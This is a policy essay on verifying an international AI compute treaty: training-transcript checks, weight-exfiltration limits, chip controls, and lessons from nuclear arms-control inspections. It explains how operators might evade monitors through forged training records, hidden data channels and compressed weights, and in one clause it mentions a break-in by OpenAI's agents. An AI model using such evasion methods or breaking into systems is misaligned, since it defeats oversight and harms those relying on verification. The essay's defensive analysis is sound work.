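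A year later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud combined several tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The tests that need little computation cover every segment and look for odd jumps in the model's error or in how far its weights moved. The verifier retrains only a small number of suspicious segments. According to the paper, the combined methods address all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then. This is weak evidence that they would also address unpublished attacks, and a government might keep its best attacks secret.

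A treaty would also face a stronger forger than the one *Proof-of-Learning* addresses, a thief who has to invent a training history for somebody else's model and gains nothing if the forgery costs more than training. The operator of a forbidden run has the true transcript to work from and might willingly spend twice the cost of the run to hide it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed tests for code and data designed to fool checks that repeat part of the training among the unsolved problems.

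The verifier can keep part of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, so the operator has to submit a transcript without knowing how inspectors will examine it. Shavit also suggests that the chip log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. The operator then can't tailor the data to fit a snapshot, because it doesn't yet know what the snapshot will contain. Logging the data in advance is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

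### What researchers had built by the end of 2026

Researchers have repeated real training steps, but on runs far smaller than those at the frontier. The model in *OPEN-1B* has 1.61 billion weights, and its 29.5-day training run used roughly one twenty-thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Donaghy and colleagues published its training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and the software for repeating any step.

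*ReplayAudit* deals with fine-tuning by a contractor that the client doesn't trust. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps exactly, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and a test system caught several kinds of false record. Directing more of the checks at steps with unusual statistics reduced the work of an audit by 49% and 67% when the contractor had changed the learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the contractor had skipped updates in a way that left the statistics looking normal. The reductions depended on setting the number of checks with knowledge of which steps were false, which a real inspector wouldn't have. The auditor also saw all the data and model states, which a rival government is unlikely to be allowed to see.

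Work on complete systems has just begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system to repeat declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project in which a government-funded institute will try to defeat monitoring equipment on 16 H100s and publish the results. It also cites an Amodo status report that found significant progress on the algorithms but rated physical security and the security of the computers that repeat the work as "not on track". Adversarial testing of recomputation had not started.

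The logging inside the chip may be the hardest part to deploy. Many chips already sold lack the hardware security it needs, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed transcript checks based on chip logs as requiring research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of traffic outside the chip instead, which is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint, but the fingerprints don't record the weights in each chip's memory.

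### Violations that records miss or reveal too late

Inspectors find the evidence only after the chip has logged it, which for a short run usually means after the weights exist. If a forbidden run takes 29 days and the next monthly sample comes three weeks later, the operator will have had the model for three weeks before anyone starts testing transcripts. Shavit notes that a verifier could act sooner by setting a lower threshold and checking chips continually, which might stop a year-long run. Records of a 3-day run can only help inspectors respond after it has finished.

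The design also depends on logging that the operator can't disable unnoticed. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protection, so he relies on inspectors finding the physical damage this would usually cause. An operator would have to tamper with every chip in the run, so a random sample would probably include one of them. A hidden fault in the firmware would be worse, because it could switch off the logging without damaging any chip. A verifier has particular reason to fear this if the chipmaker is in the operator's country.

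Some chips do work other than AI training, such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell the two apart and would exempt some chips from logging until one exists, but an operator could then hide a training run on the exempt chips.

Inspectors can sample only registered chips. About 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If those chips were unregistered, no number of checks on the other 20 million would reveal the run.

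### How long to keep the records

The operator has to keep its records at least until inspectors can sample the chips, demand the transcripts and test them. Keeping the records longer gives the verifier more chances to detect a violation. If one month's sample has a 90% chance of exposing a 30-day run, a second independent sample raises this to 99%. The verifier could also check half as many chips each month and take two months to reach 90%, which would save work but give the operator another month with the model.

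Storage costs depend mainly on the checkpoints. *ReplayAudit* stresses that weights alone are not enough to restart training: the auditor also needs the optimizer's running averages, the random-number state and the position in the data. At 12 bytes per weight, a typical minimum, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 12 terabytes. An operator could save space by keeping fewer checkpoints, but each segment between them would then take longer to repeat. For a 29-day run on 100,000 chips and a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips, the trade-off looks like this:

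| Time between checkpoints | Storage | Time to repeat one segment | Time to repeat 22 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 petabytes | 4 days | 3 months |
| 1 minute | 500 petabytes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.5 days |

Checking twenty-two segments would give a 90% chance of finding a false one if a tenth of all segments were false. Exactly repeatable training would ease the trade-off, because the operator could store a hash for every step and only a few full checkpoints, then regenerate any intermediate state the verifier asked for. The trusted cluster would confirm that this state matched its hash and repeat a single step from there.

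Another way to save storage is to test the run in installments. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientists' training runs, the scientist publishes a hash of the checkpoints after each epoch (one pass through the data). A random draw then selects the segments to test, and the scientist deletes the rest. The scientist never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected segments.

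Deleting records early is a serious disadvantage for a treaty, because if researchers discover a new kind of forgery two years later, inspectors can look for it only in the records that still exist. But an archive with hundreds of versions of a frontier model and all its training data would tempt spies, so operators would want to destroy it as soon as possible.

A workable rule would probably require different records to be kept for different lengths of time. Hashes take up almost no space and reveal almost nothing, so the verifier could keep them indefinitely. The operator could delete most checkpoints after perhaps a year, once inspectors had drawn several samples and settled any disputes. It should keep the segments that inspectors tested, along with the settings and the sequence of training data, for longer. It should also keep the starting and final weights for as long as it uses the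 model or trains new ones from it, because a later run might begin where this one stopped. When a chip breaks, inspectors should read its log before they watch it being destroyed.

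## Why model weights cannot be counted, and what can be checked instead

Logs and weight snapshots can show that a training run took place and which weights it produced, but not where those weights are now. Suppose an operator admits to a forbidden run, hands over the drive that holds the model and lets inspectors watch technicians wipe the servers. The operator may still have another copy of the model in a safe, and the inspectors can't tell from the handover or the wiping whether it does.

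### Proving possession and proving absence

An operator can easily prove that it holds a particular file, for example by having a trusted computer match it to an earlier hash, as with training records. An old hash on its own proves only that the operator once had the file. To check that it still does, the verifier can send a random number and ask for the hash of the number and the file together, which nobody can compute without access to the whole file. The verifier can also pick some questions and a random seed, and compare the operator's answers with those from a reference copy.

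An operator with one copy passes these tests, and so does an operator with twenty. A test should change the verifier's opinion only if the result is more likely in one case than in the other:

odds of a hidden copy after the test = odds before × P(pass, if there is a hidden copy) / P(pass, if there is none)

The test is certain to give the same result whether or not a hidden copy exists. If the verifier thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden copy before the test, it should still think so afterward. Chips are different, because a chip in front of the inspector can't also be in another building.

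Searching for copies of the weights doesn't help much. If the operator changes a single weight slightly, the file has a new hash but the model behaves as before. An encrypted file looks like random data. An extra copy would also be hard to notice among the many lawful ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a trillion weights at one byte each. A fleet of 100,000 H100s serving that model would hold about 6,250 copies, and the number would change whenever servers restarted.

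### What a proof of erasure covers

A deletion certificate is a signed statement that somebody wiped or shredded a particular drive. A proof of secure erasure tests the device instead. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for a hash of all of it together with a new random number. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns the correct hash has no room left for its old contents. Filling a two-terabyte drive over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes.

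The test works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and has cut the device off from other machines. A server with a second, undeclared drive could pass while still storing the model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) mentions such drives as a way to evade scheduled memory wipes. Inspectors can open a server and look for them, but even a good proof covers only the device tested, and inspectors can't search every place in a country where a copy could be kept.

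Erasure is still useful because regular wipes make it harder for an operator to build up progress on a hidden job, and each wiped site is one fewer place where thieves could steal the weights. It also helps to have operators sign a declaration that no copies remain. Wiping drives cannot prove the declaration true, but a whistleblower could disprove it by revealing a single surviving copy.

### The time before the first copy leaves

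The detection window for weights opens when useful weights exist. That can be before the training run ends, because the operator saves checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may work nearly as well as the finished model. The window closes when the first copy leaves the places the verifier monitors. Until then, other governments can insist that the operator seal the file or destroy every device that has held it.

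Inspectors may have very little time to detect a transfer of model weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An operator that controls the building doesn't need the link, since a technician can carry the weights out on a drive.

Once a model's weights are stolen, published or secretly backed up, a verifier can never again account for every copy. Everyone will know about a publication, but a theft may go unnoticed for months, and another state may then have the model too. If the operator makes a secret backup, the verifier could guard the original for years without learning that another copy exists.

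In a 2024 study of weight security, the research organization RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

A more recent case involved Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts open models for other businesses. Intruders entered its development systems on October 24, 2026. The company noticed suspicious activity the same day, but its November statement still listed model weights among the compromised data, according to Inc. Russia. In an earlier breach that autumn, intruders had reached partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). A hosting company's defenses are a poor guide to a frontier developer's, but even same-day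 detection could be far too slow, because a large model can cross a fast link in 13 minutes.

Some developers publish their weights deliberately, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot says the model trails the best from OpenAI and Anthropic but performs at frontier level in some categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone can run such a model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, so an agreement could forbid further releases but could not recall Kimi K3.

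A ban on releases would also meet resistance. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need capable models too. CBS News gives the example of Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on closed models blocked some of the work.

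### How well developers protect weights

RAND grades the security of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND described level 5 as "currently not possible".

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had itself acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic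 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

A verifier's problem is harder than these levels suggest, because RAND assumes that the owner wants to keep the weights in, while a verifier has to consider that the owner may want to get a copy out. The owner hires the guards and holds the encryption keys, so even perfect security against foreign spies would not stop it from making a backup for its own government. The verifier would need its own seals, instruments and people at every exit.

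The drawbacks of better security may be less of an obstacle under an agreement than they are now. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, says better security would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access. Free Press Journal notes that such measures could slow development. A company competing with rivals has good reason to avoid that, but governments that have agreed to slow down might not mind.

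### Keeping weights inside a few sites

If a verifier can't count copies of a model's weights, it can try to keep them from leaving a data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to do this and then monitoring the data center closely. The operator would first have to gather its copies on a few controlled systems, because a thief needs only the least protected copy.

A site that serves users has to send out answers, and an operator could hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning answers on a separate machine. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software picks each token from the likely ones using random numbers generated from a seed. With the same model and seed, nearly every choice should be the same, with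 the few exceptions caused by small rounding differences. If someone has altered the text to carry hidden data, it should therefore differ from the rerun.

In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this check reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If a site sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, at most 5 gigabytes could be stolen weights, and a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to leak instead of one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a running alarm that a verifier can read after every answer, like the one proposed for power meters. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token still went undetected over 250 answers, so a small secret could get out.

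The operator could also bypass the monitored cables with hidden radio transmitters, vibrations in pipes or signals on power lines. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how much data any such channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with jammers. To limit a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

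MIRI proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second, because blocking every bit would cost far more. It estimates that the parts would cost 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks they surround. The proposal is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects governments to build a prototype and try to defeat it before they rely on it.

The table compares an open link with these two limits, for models stored at one byte per weight.

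| Weights in the model | Open link, 10 gigabits per second | Hidden in answers, 5 gigabytes a day | Hidden channel, 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 13 minutes | 200 days | 51 years |
| 70 billion | 56 seconds | 14 days | 3.5 years |
| 7 billion | 6 seconds | 34 hours | 130 days |

The last column is less reassuring for a large site, which would need many enclosures. In MIRI's example, one enclosure surrounds eight racks holding 576 chips, so a site with 100,000 chips would need 174 enclosures. If each leaked a different part of a 70-billion-weight model at 5 kilobits per second, together they would leak the whole model in about a week. The verifier therefore has to enforce the limit for the whole building as well as for each enclosure.

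Compression shortens all of these times. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to 1.15 bits per weight with little loss of quality. At that compression, sending a 70-billion-weight model at 5 kilobits per second would take six months instead of three and a half years. They also found signs that larger models may compress even better.

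Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model that takes months or years to leak may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. That is a good argument if the thief is a commercial rival. If governments fear the model because it could help someone build a weapon, a year's delay gives them time to prepare but doesn't make the model harmless.

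Capabilities can also leave a site without the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Rerunning those answers would not reveal distillation, because every one of them could be genuine. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the original, but an agreement that covered only the weight file would leave this route open.

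### Checking which model is running

Since a verifier will never find every copy, it could also try to stop anyone from using forbidden models. The agreement would list approved models by their hashes, and operators could run only those on registered chips. MIRI includes compliance with this rule among the claims that network taps could help verify. The taps would record requests and answers, and a trusted computer would rerun a sample of the requests on the model the operator declared.

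These comparisons can detect small differences between models. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related method that could, within 300 tokens, distinguish a model from a version of itself compressed to 4 bits per weight. An entirely different model, or an approved one that the operator had retrained, would probably be easier to spot. Cryptographic proofs could confirm the same thing without a rerun, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023.

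Sampling covers only the answers that pass through a tap. A hidden channel of 5 kilobits per second is far too slow for sending out weights, but it can carry about 100 words of text a second. An operator could run an unlisted model inside an enclosure and send out its answers through such a channel. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that the verifier has to know about all inference. The verifier would have to account for the chips' working time as well as their answers, and the checks on energy use described earlier are still too imprecise for that.

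The operator would first have to get the unlisted model into the enclosure. A limit on hidden traffic also applies to incoming data, so a large model would take years to arrive unless somebody carried it in or disguised it as an approved file. A small model could arrive in a few months, or sooner if compressed. The operator could avoid having to bring a model in by retraining an approved one inside the enclosure.

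### Limiting the hardware for running a model

A copy of a model's weights is useless without chips to run it, but running one takes few chips. Sixteen H100s can hold a trillion one-byte weights, and a single H100 can hold 70 billion. According to MIRI, one modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. A limit on chips could not realistically keep a state from having one spare rack.

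A hardware limit can restrict how many copies work at once. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. A chip running at 10% of its top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would produce 50 tokens a second, roughly enough for one busy AI agent. Ten thousand hidden chips would therefore support about 10,000 agents, and sixteen chips would support about sixteen. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which could raise the number of agents per chip tenfold or more.

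Whether a limit on chips is enough depends on what the parties fear. It directly addresses the worry that a rival will put a million AI researchers to work, but does very little about the worry that one copy of a model could help someone design a pathogen.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a limit on the connections between chips. Chips in groups of, say, 128 would have fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else, fast enough for text but too slow for training across many groups. The slow links would also make unlisted weights take longer to load. By the estimate quoted earlier, a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents receives an average of 20 kilobytes of text a second. Even if the limit were ten times that, a one-terabyte model would take 58 days to load, though a model with 70 billion weights would take only four.

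Small models are hard to control by any of these methods. Someone can quickly copy a model with seven billion weights off a site and run it on a good desktop computer that no agreement would register. If better training methods give small models dangerous capabilities, these controls will protect less and less.

### Further training from a copy

An operator with a copy of a model can also start another training run from it. Suppose an agreement forbids models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an operator has a secret copy of a model that took 9 × 10²⁵. The model needs only 10²⁵ more to reach the limit, which 100,000 chips can supply in 2.9 days, compared with 29 days for a run from scratch. With four random visits a year, the chance of catching the run falls from about 28% to 3%.

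Brown and colleagues provide some evidence of how much of the original training a copy preserves. To restore their compressed model, which had 1.5 billion weights, they trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to create it. Randomly set weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so nearly all of the restored model's ability came from the copy. If the same share of computation were enough for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, restoring it would take about 10²² FLOP, or roughly ten hours on 1,000 chips. Seferis and Fist would have cloud providers start recording jobs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times more. However, restoring old abilities is easier than adding new ones, and the experiment used a very small model.

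A treaty could count the original computation toward the new run, as it would for a paused run, but that wouldn't help if the operator kept its copy of the model secret. Published models are a different problem because everyone can lawfully start from them. A threshold meant for training from scratch would then allow too much training, and negotiators might have to base it on how much training anyone may add to the best public model.

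### Before the weights exist, or under guard afterward

One response is that an agreement has to apply before dangerous weights exist. RAND's study was written for companies protecting their models and doesn't argue for such an agreement, but it supplies much of the reasoning. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so whoever gets a copy avoids nearly all of the expense. Since nobody can reverse the copying or prove that it didn't happen, the last reliable opportunity to intervene is while the operator still needs many chips for a long time.

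The opposing view is that secured weights can be treated almost as objects. If an operator trains a model inside a guarded site and all copies stay in such sites, inspectors can keep a list of where the model is. RAND points out that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Supporters can also object that acting only before training does not help with the models an agreement permits. Governments might want a powerful model for medicine or cyber defense, and they would then have to guard it.

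I think weights differ most from objects when the guarding fails. If the cameras in a chip hall stop working for a weekend, inspectors can recount the chips on Monday, but if the limit on outbound traffic stops working for 13 minutes, no later inspection can restore the verifier's confidence, much as nobody can account for every descendant of a bacterial culture once a sample has gone missing. Continuity of knowledge therefore has to begin with the first useful checkpoint and never lapse. Models that have already run on ordinary servers can't meet that condition, however well someone guards them from now on.

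Leading developers are reportedly at or below level 3, so the case for acting before the weights exist is stronger for now. Guarding weights can still give the verifier extra weeks or months, especially with very large models. The agreement should specify in advance what happens after an unexplained gap. The safest rule would be to assume that a copy got out and tighten the limits on chips and further training.

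## What arms-control treaties learned from counting objects

Nuclear inspectors have often had to decide what to believe after an unexplained gap. Arms-control targets resemble those of an AI agreement in how long they last. Missiles and uranium exist for decades, a test explosion is over in a moment, and someone can regrow a microbe from a small sample.

### New START's register of missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

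Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many warheads they had on deployed missiles, in total and at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each government had to notify the other when one moved or changed status. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair facilities. They carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications in about nine years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is about 60 notifications for each inspection, so the inspections mainly served to check what the two governments had reported.

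At a missile base, the hosts declared the number of warheads on every missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this ten times a year. Suppose a state had 500 deployed missiles and had put an undeclared warhead on 100 of them. If inspectors were equally likely to choose any missile, ten checks would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one false declaration. With extra warheads on only ten missiles, the chance would be 18%. Cheating on a large scale was therefore much riskier than going slightly over the limit.

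The treaty also restricted where weapons could be. A missile that was not deployed had to be at a permitted kind of site, or in transit for no more than 30 days. A single missile in an ordinary warehouse would have been a violation, regardless of how many missiles the country had in total.

The totals depended on the counting rules. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, however many it carried. Under that rule, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). New START counted the warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. A total in H100-equivalents would likewise depend on the rule for converting different chips.

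The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia stopped sending data and notifications, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States then withheld its own. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But the department could not certify that Russia had complied, because Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have gone slightly over for part of it. The report added that inspections and data would have helped but would not have removed all doubt about the exact number.

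According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that assessment relied on national technical means, which are satellites and other intelligence methods that need no on-site access. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, thinks these methods can probably confirm compliance with the launcher limits, but that the warhead limit is harder to check without inspections and notifications. Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

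The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Nothing had replaced it by late October, according to the Vietnamese news report *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026). Each country can now add warheads it holds in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, while its submarines would take many months. If both countries loaded everything they could, their arsenals could nearly double.

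An agreement on chips could copy much of this design, including the rule that any chip outside a declared site is a violation. If inspections then stopped, data centers would remain visible, like silos, while the number of chips inside would become uncertain, like the number of warheads. A nuclear missile, however, has no civilian use, so a government that knows how many its rival has deployed knows most of what the treaty limits. It would learn much less from the number of chips, because an operator could switch the chips from serving users to forbidden training within a day or so, whereas a submarine has to return to port to take on more warheads.

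### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A limit of zero makes verification easier, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and the SS-25 left the factory in a closed canister, so a satellite could not have shown which missile was inside.

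The United States therefore stationed inspectors at the factory gate around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. The Americans could check any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 stage, and could open a few canisters a year. They had to be there permanently because a mobile missile is hard to find once it has left the factory. After a complete first count, a verifier can keep its total up to date with a simple sum:

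missiles now = missiles at the first count + missiles that left the factory − missiles destroyed

Missiles still exist after they leave the factory, but each departure is a brief event. If nobody watches the gate for a week, the total number of missiles remains uncertain until inspectors can count them all again.

INF inspections ended in 2001, but monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I until 2009. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia rejected later American attempts to restore it under New START. New START instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. This was much less intrusive, but it depended on Russia sending the notice.

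Inspectors at a factory gate also see only what passes through it. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The missile came from a different manufacturer than the one whose gate inspectors had monitored. By the American account, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some cases, and over shorter distances from a mobile one, so neither set of tests revealed a violation by itself. An operator could similarly split a training run so that no single part reveals a violation.

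For AI, the equivalent would be stationing inspectors at chip factories. There are few of them, and a factory that makes both phone chips and AI chips poses much the same problem as Votkinsk. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore every vehicle too small to hold a missile stage, whereas a person can carry an AI chip in a pocket. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 come to nearly 9,000 chips a day. Inspectors could hardly search everything that leaves the factory, so they would have to follow batches through it. Votkinsk also belonged to a party to the treaty. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

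### How the IAEA lost count of Iran's uranium

Weighing and analyzing nuclear material takes time, so IAEA inspectors try not to repeat it. After measuring a container, they close it with a numbered seal and may point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording has no gap, the old measurement is still valid. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." When the record is broken, they have to measure the material again, if they can still find it.

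The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA extra rights in Iran, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped applying those provisions. The cameras kept running for a time, but Iran held on to the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the equipment. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at the enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built and put elsewhere.

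The uranium count remained valid until June 2025. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day until then, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA's report of November 13, 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the sequence of events. The agency stopped its checks when the strikes began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in September 2025 and declared that agreement void in November.

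The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which would contain as much as 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the estimate dates from June 13, 2025, and is not an inventory of what Iran has now. The whereabouts of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

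Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. They planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency also lost track of centrifuge production in 2021, so it has little basis for estimating what machines could be there.

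The IAEA now says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. As Tabnak points out, this does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Even with full access, they might not restore the count. Suppose they found 400 kilograms of Iran's most enriched uranium. The bombing might have scattered the other 41 kilograms, or Iran might have hidden them. If all 41 kilograms were enriched to 60%, they would amount to about one significant quantity, and a rival government would probably assume that Iran had hidden them.

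Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Business Times reports that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the offer could tempt inspectors to spy. On November 19, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let the inspectors return, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

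Seals and cameras could keep a chip count valid between visits in the same way, and a war could make the count unreliable just as suddenly. A register of data centers would also be a list of targets, so a government that expected an attack might stop updating it. The main difference is that recounting chips wouldn't show what they had trained. Inspectors who returned to find all of Iran's uranium in its old form would know that none of it had gone into a bomb. But if they recounted 100,000 chips after 17 months and found none missing, the chips could still have completed 17 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, at 29 days each.

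### North Korea's plutonium samples

Inspectors can sometimes reconstruct an event they did not witness. In its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant to collect dust.

Plutonium from a reactor includes plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

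2^(t/14.3) − 1

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago plutonium was separated. The ratio is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Samples from North Korea had different ages, which pointed to several separation operations between 1989 and 1991. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one operation, the samples should all have had the same age.

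The samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, but they couldn't show how much plutonium it had left out. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea kept undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips have no equivalent of americium, so any record of their past work has to come from logs. Model weights might offer a few clues if inspectors could obtain them. An operator could not easily claim that a model finished training in February if the model knows about events in March, although it could say that it added the knowledge in a small later update. But an operator can keep weights out of the building when inspectors come, while North Korea could not remove every trace of plutonium from its plant.

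### Listening for nuclear tests

An underground nuclear test is over in less than a second, but it sends out seismic waves that cross borders. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three, each at the site of a suspicious tremor. The tremor would show inspectors where to go, and a real test would have left a radioactive cavity there. If 70 tremors a year looked suspicious, seven inspections would cover the most suspicious tenth. A small quota can therefore work for events if a remote signal picks out the suspicious ones and the evidence lasts until inspectors arrive.

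Smaller tests are harder to pick out. In hard rock, an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT (one kiloton) registers at about magnitude 4.5, and one a tenth as powerful at about 3.7. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so monitors must distinguish the smaller test from five or six times as many earthquakes. Lowering a compute threshold has a similar effect, because operators run many more small training jobs than large ones.

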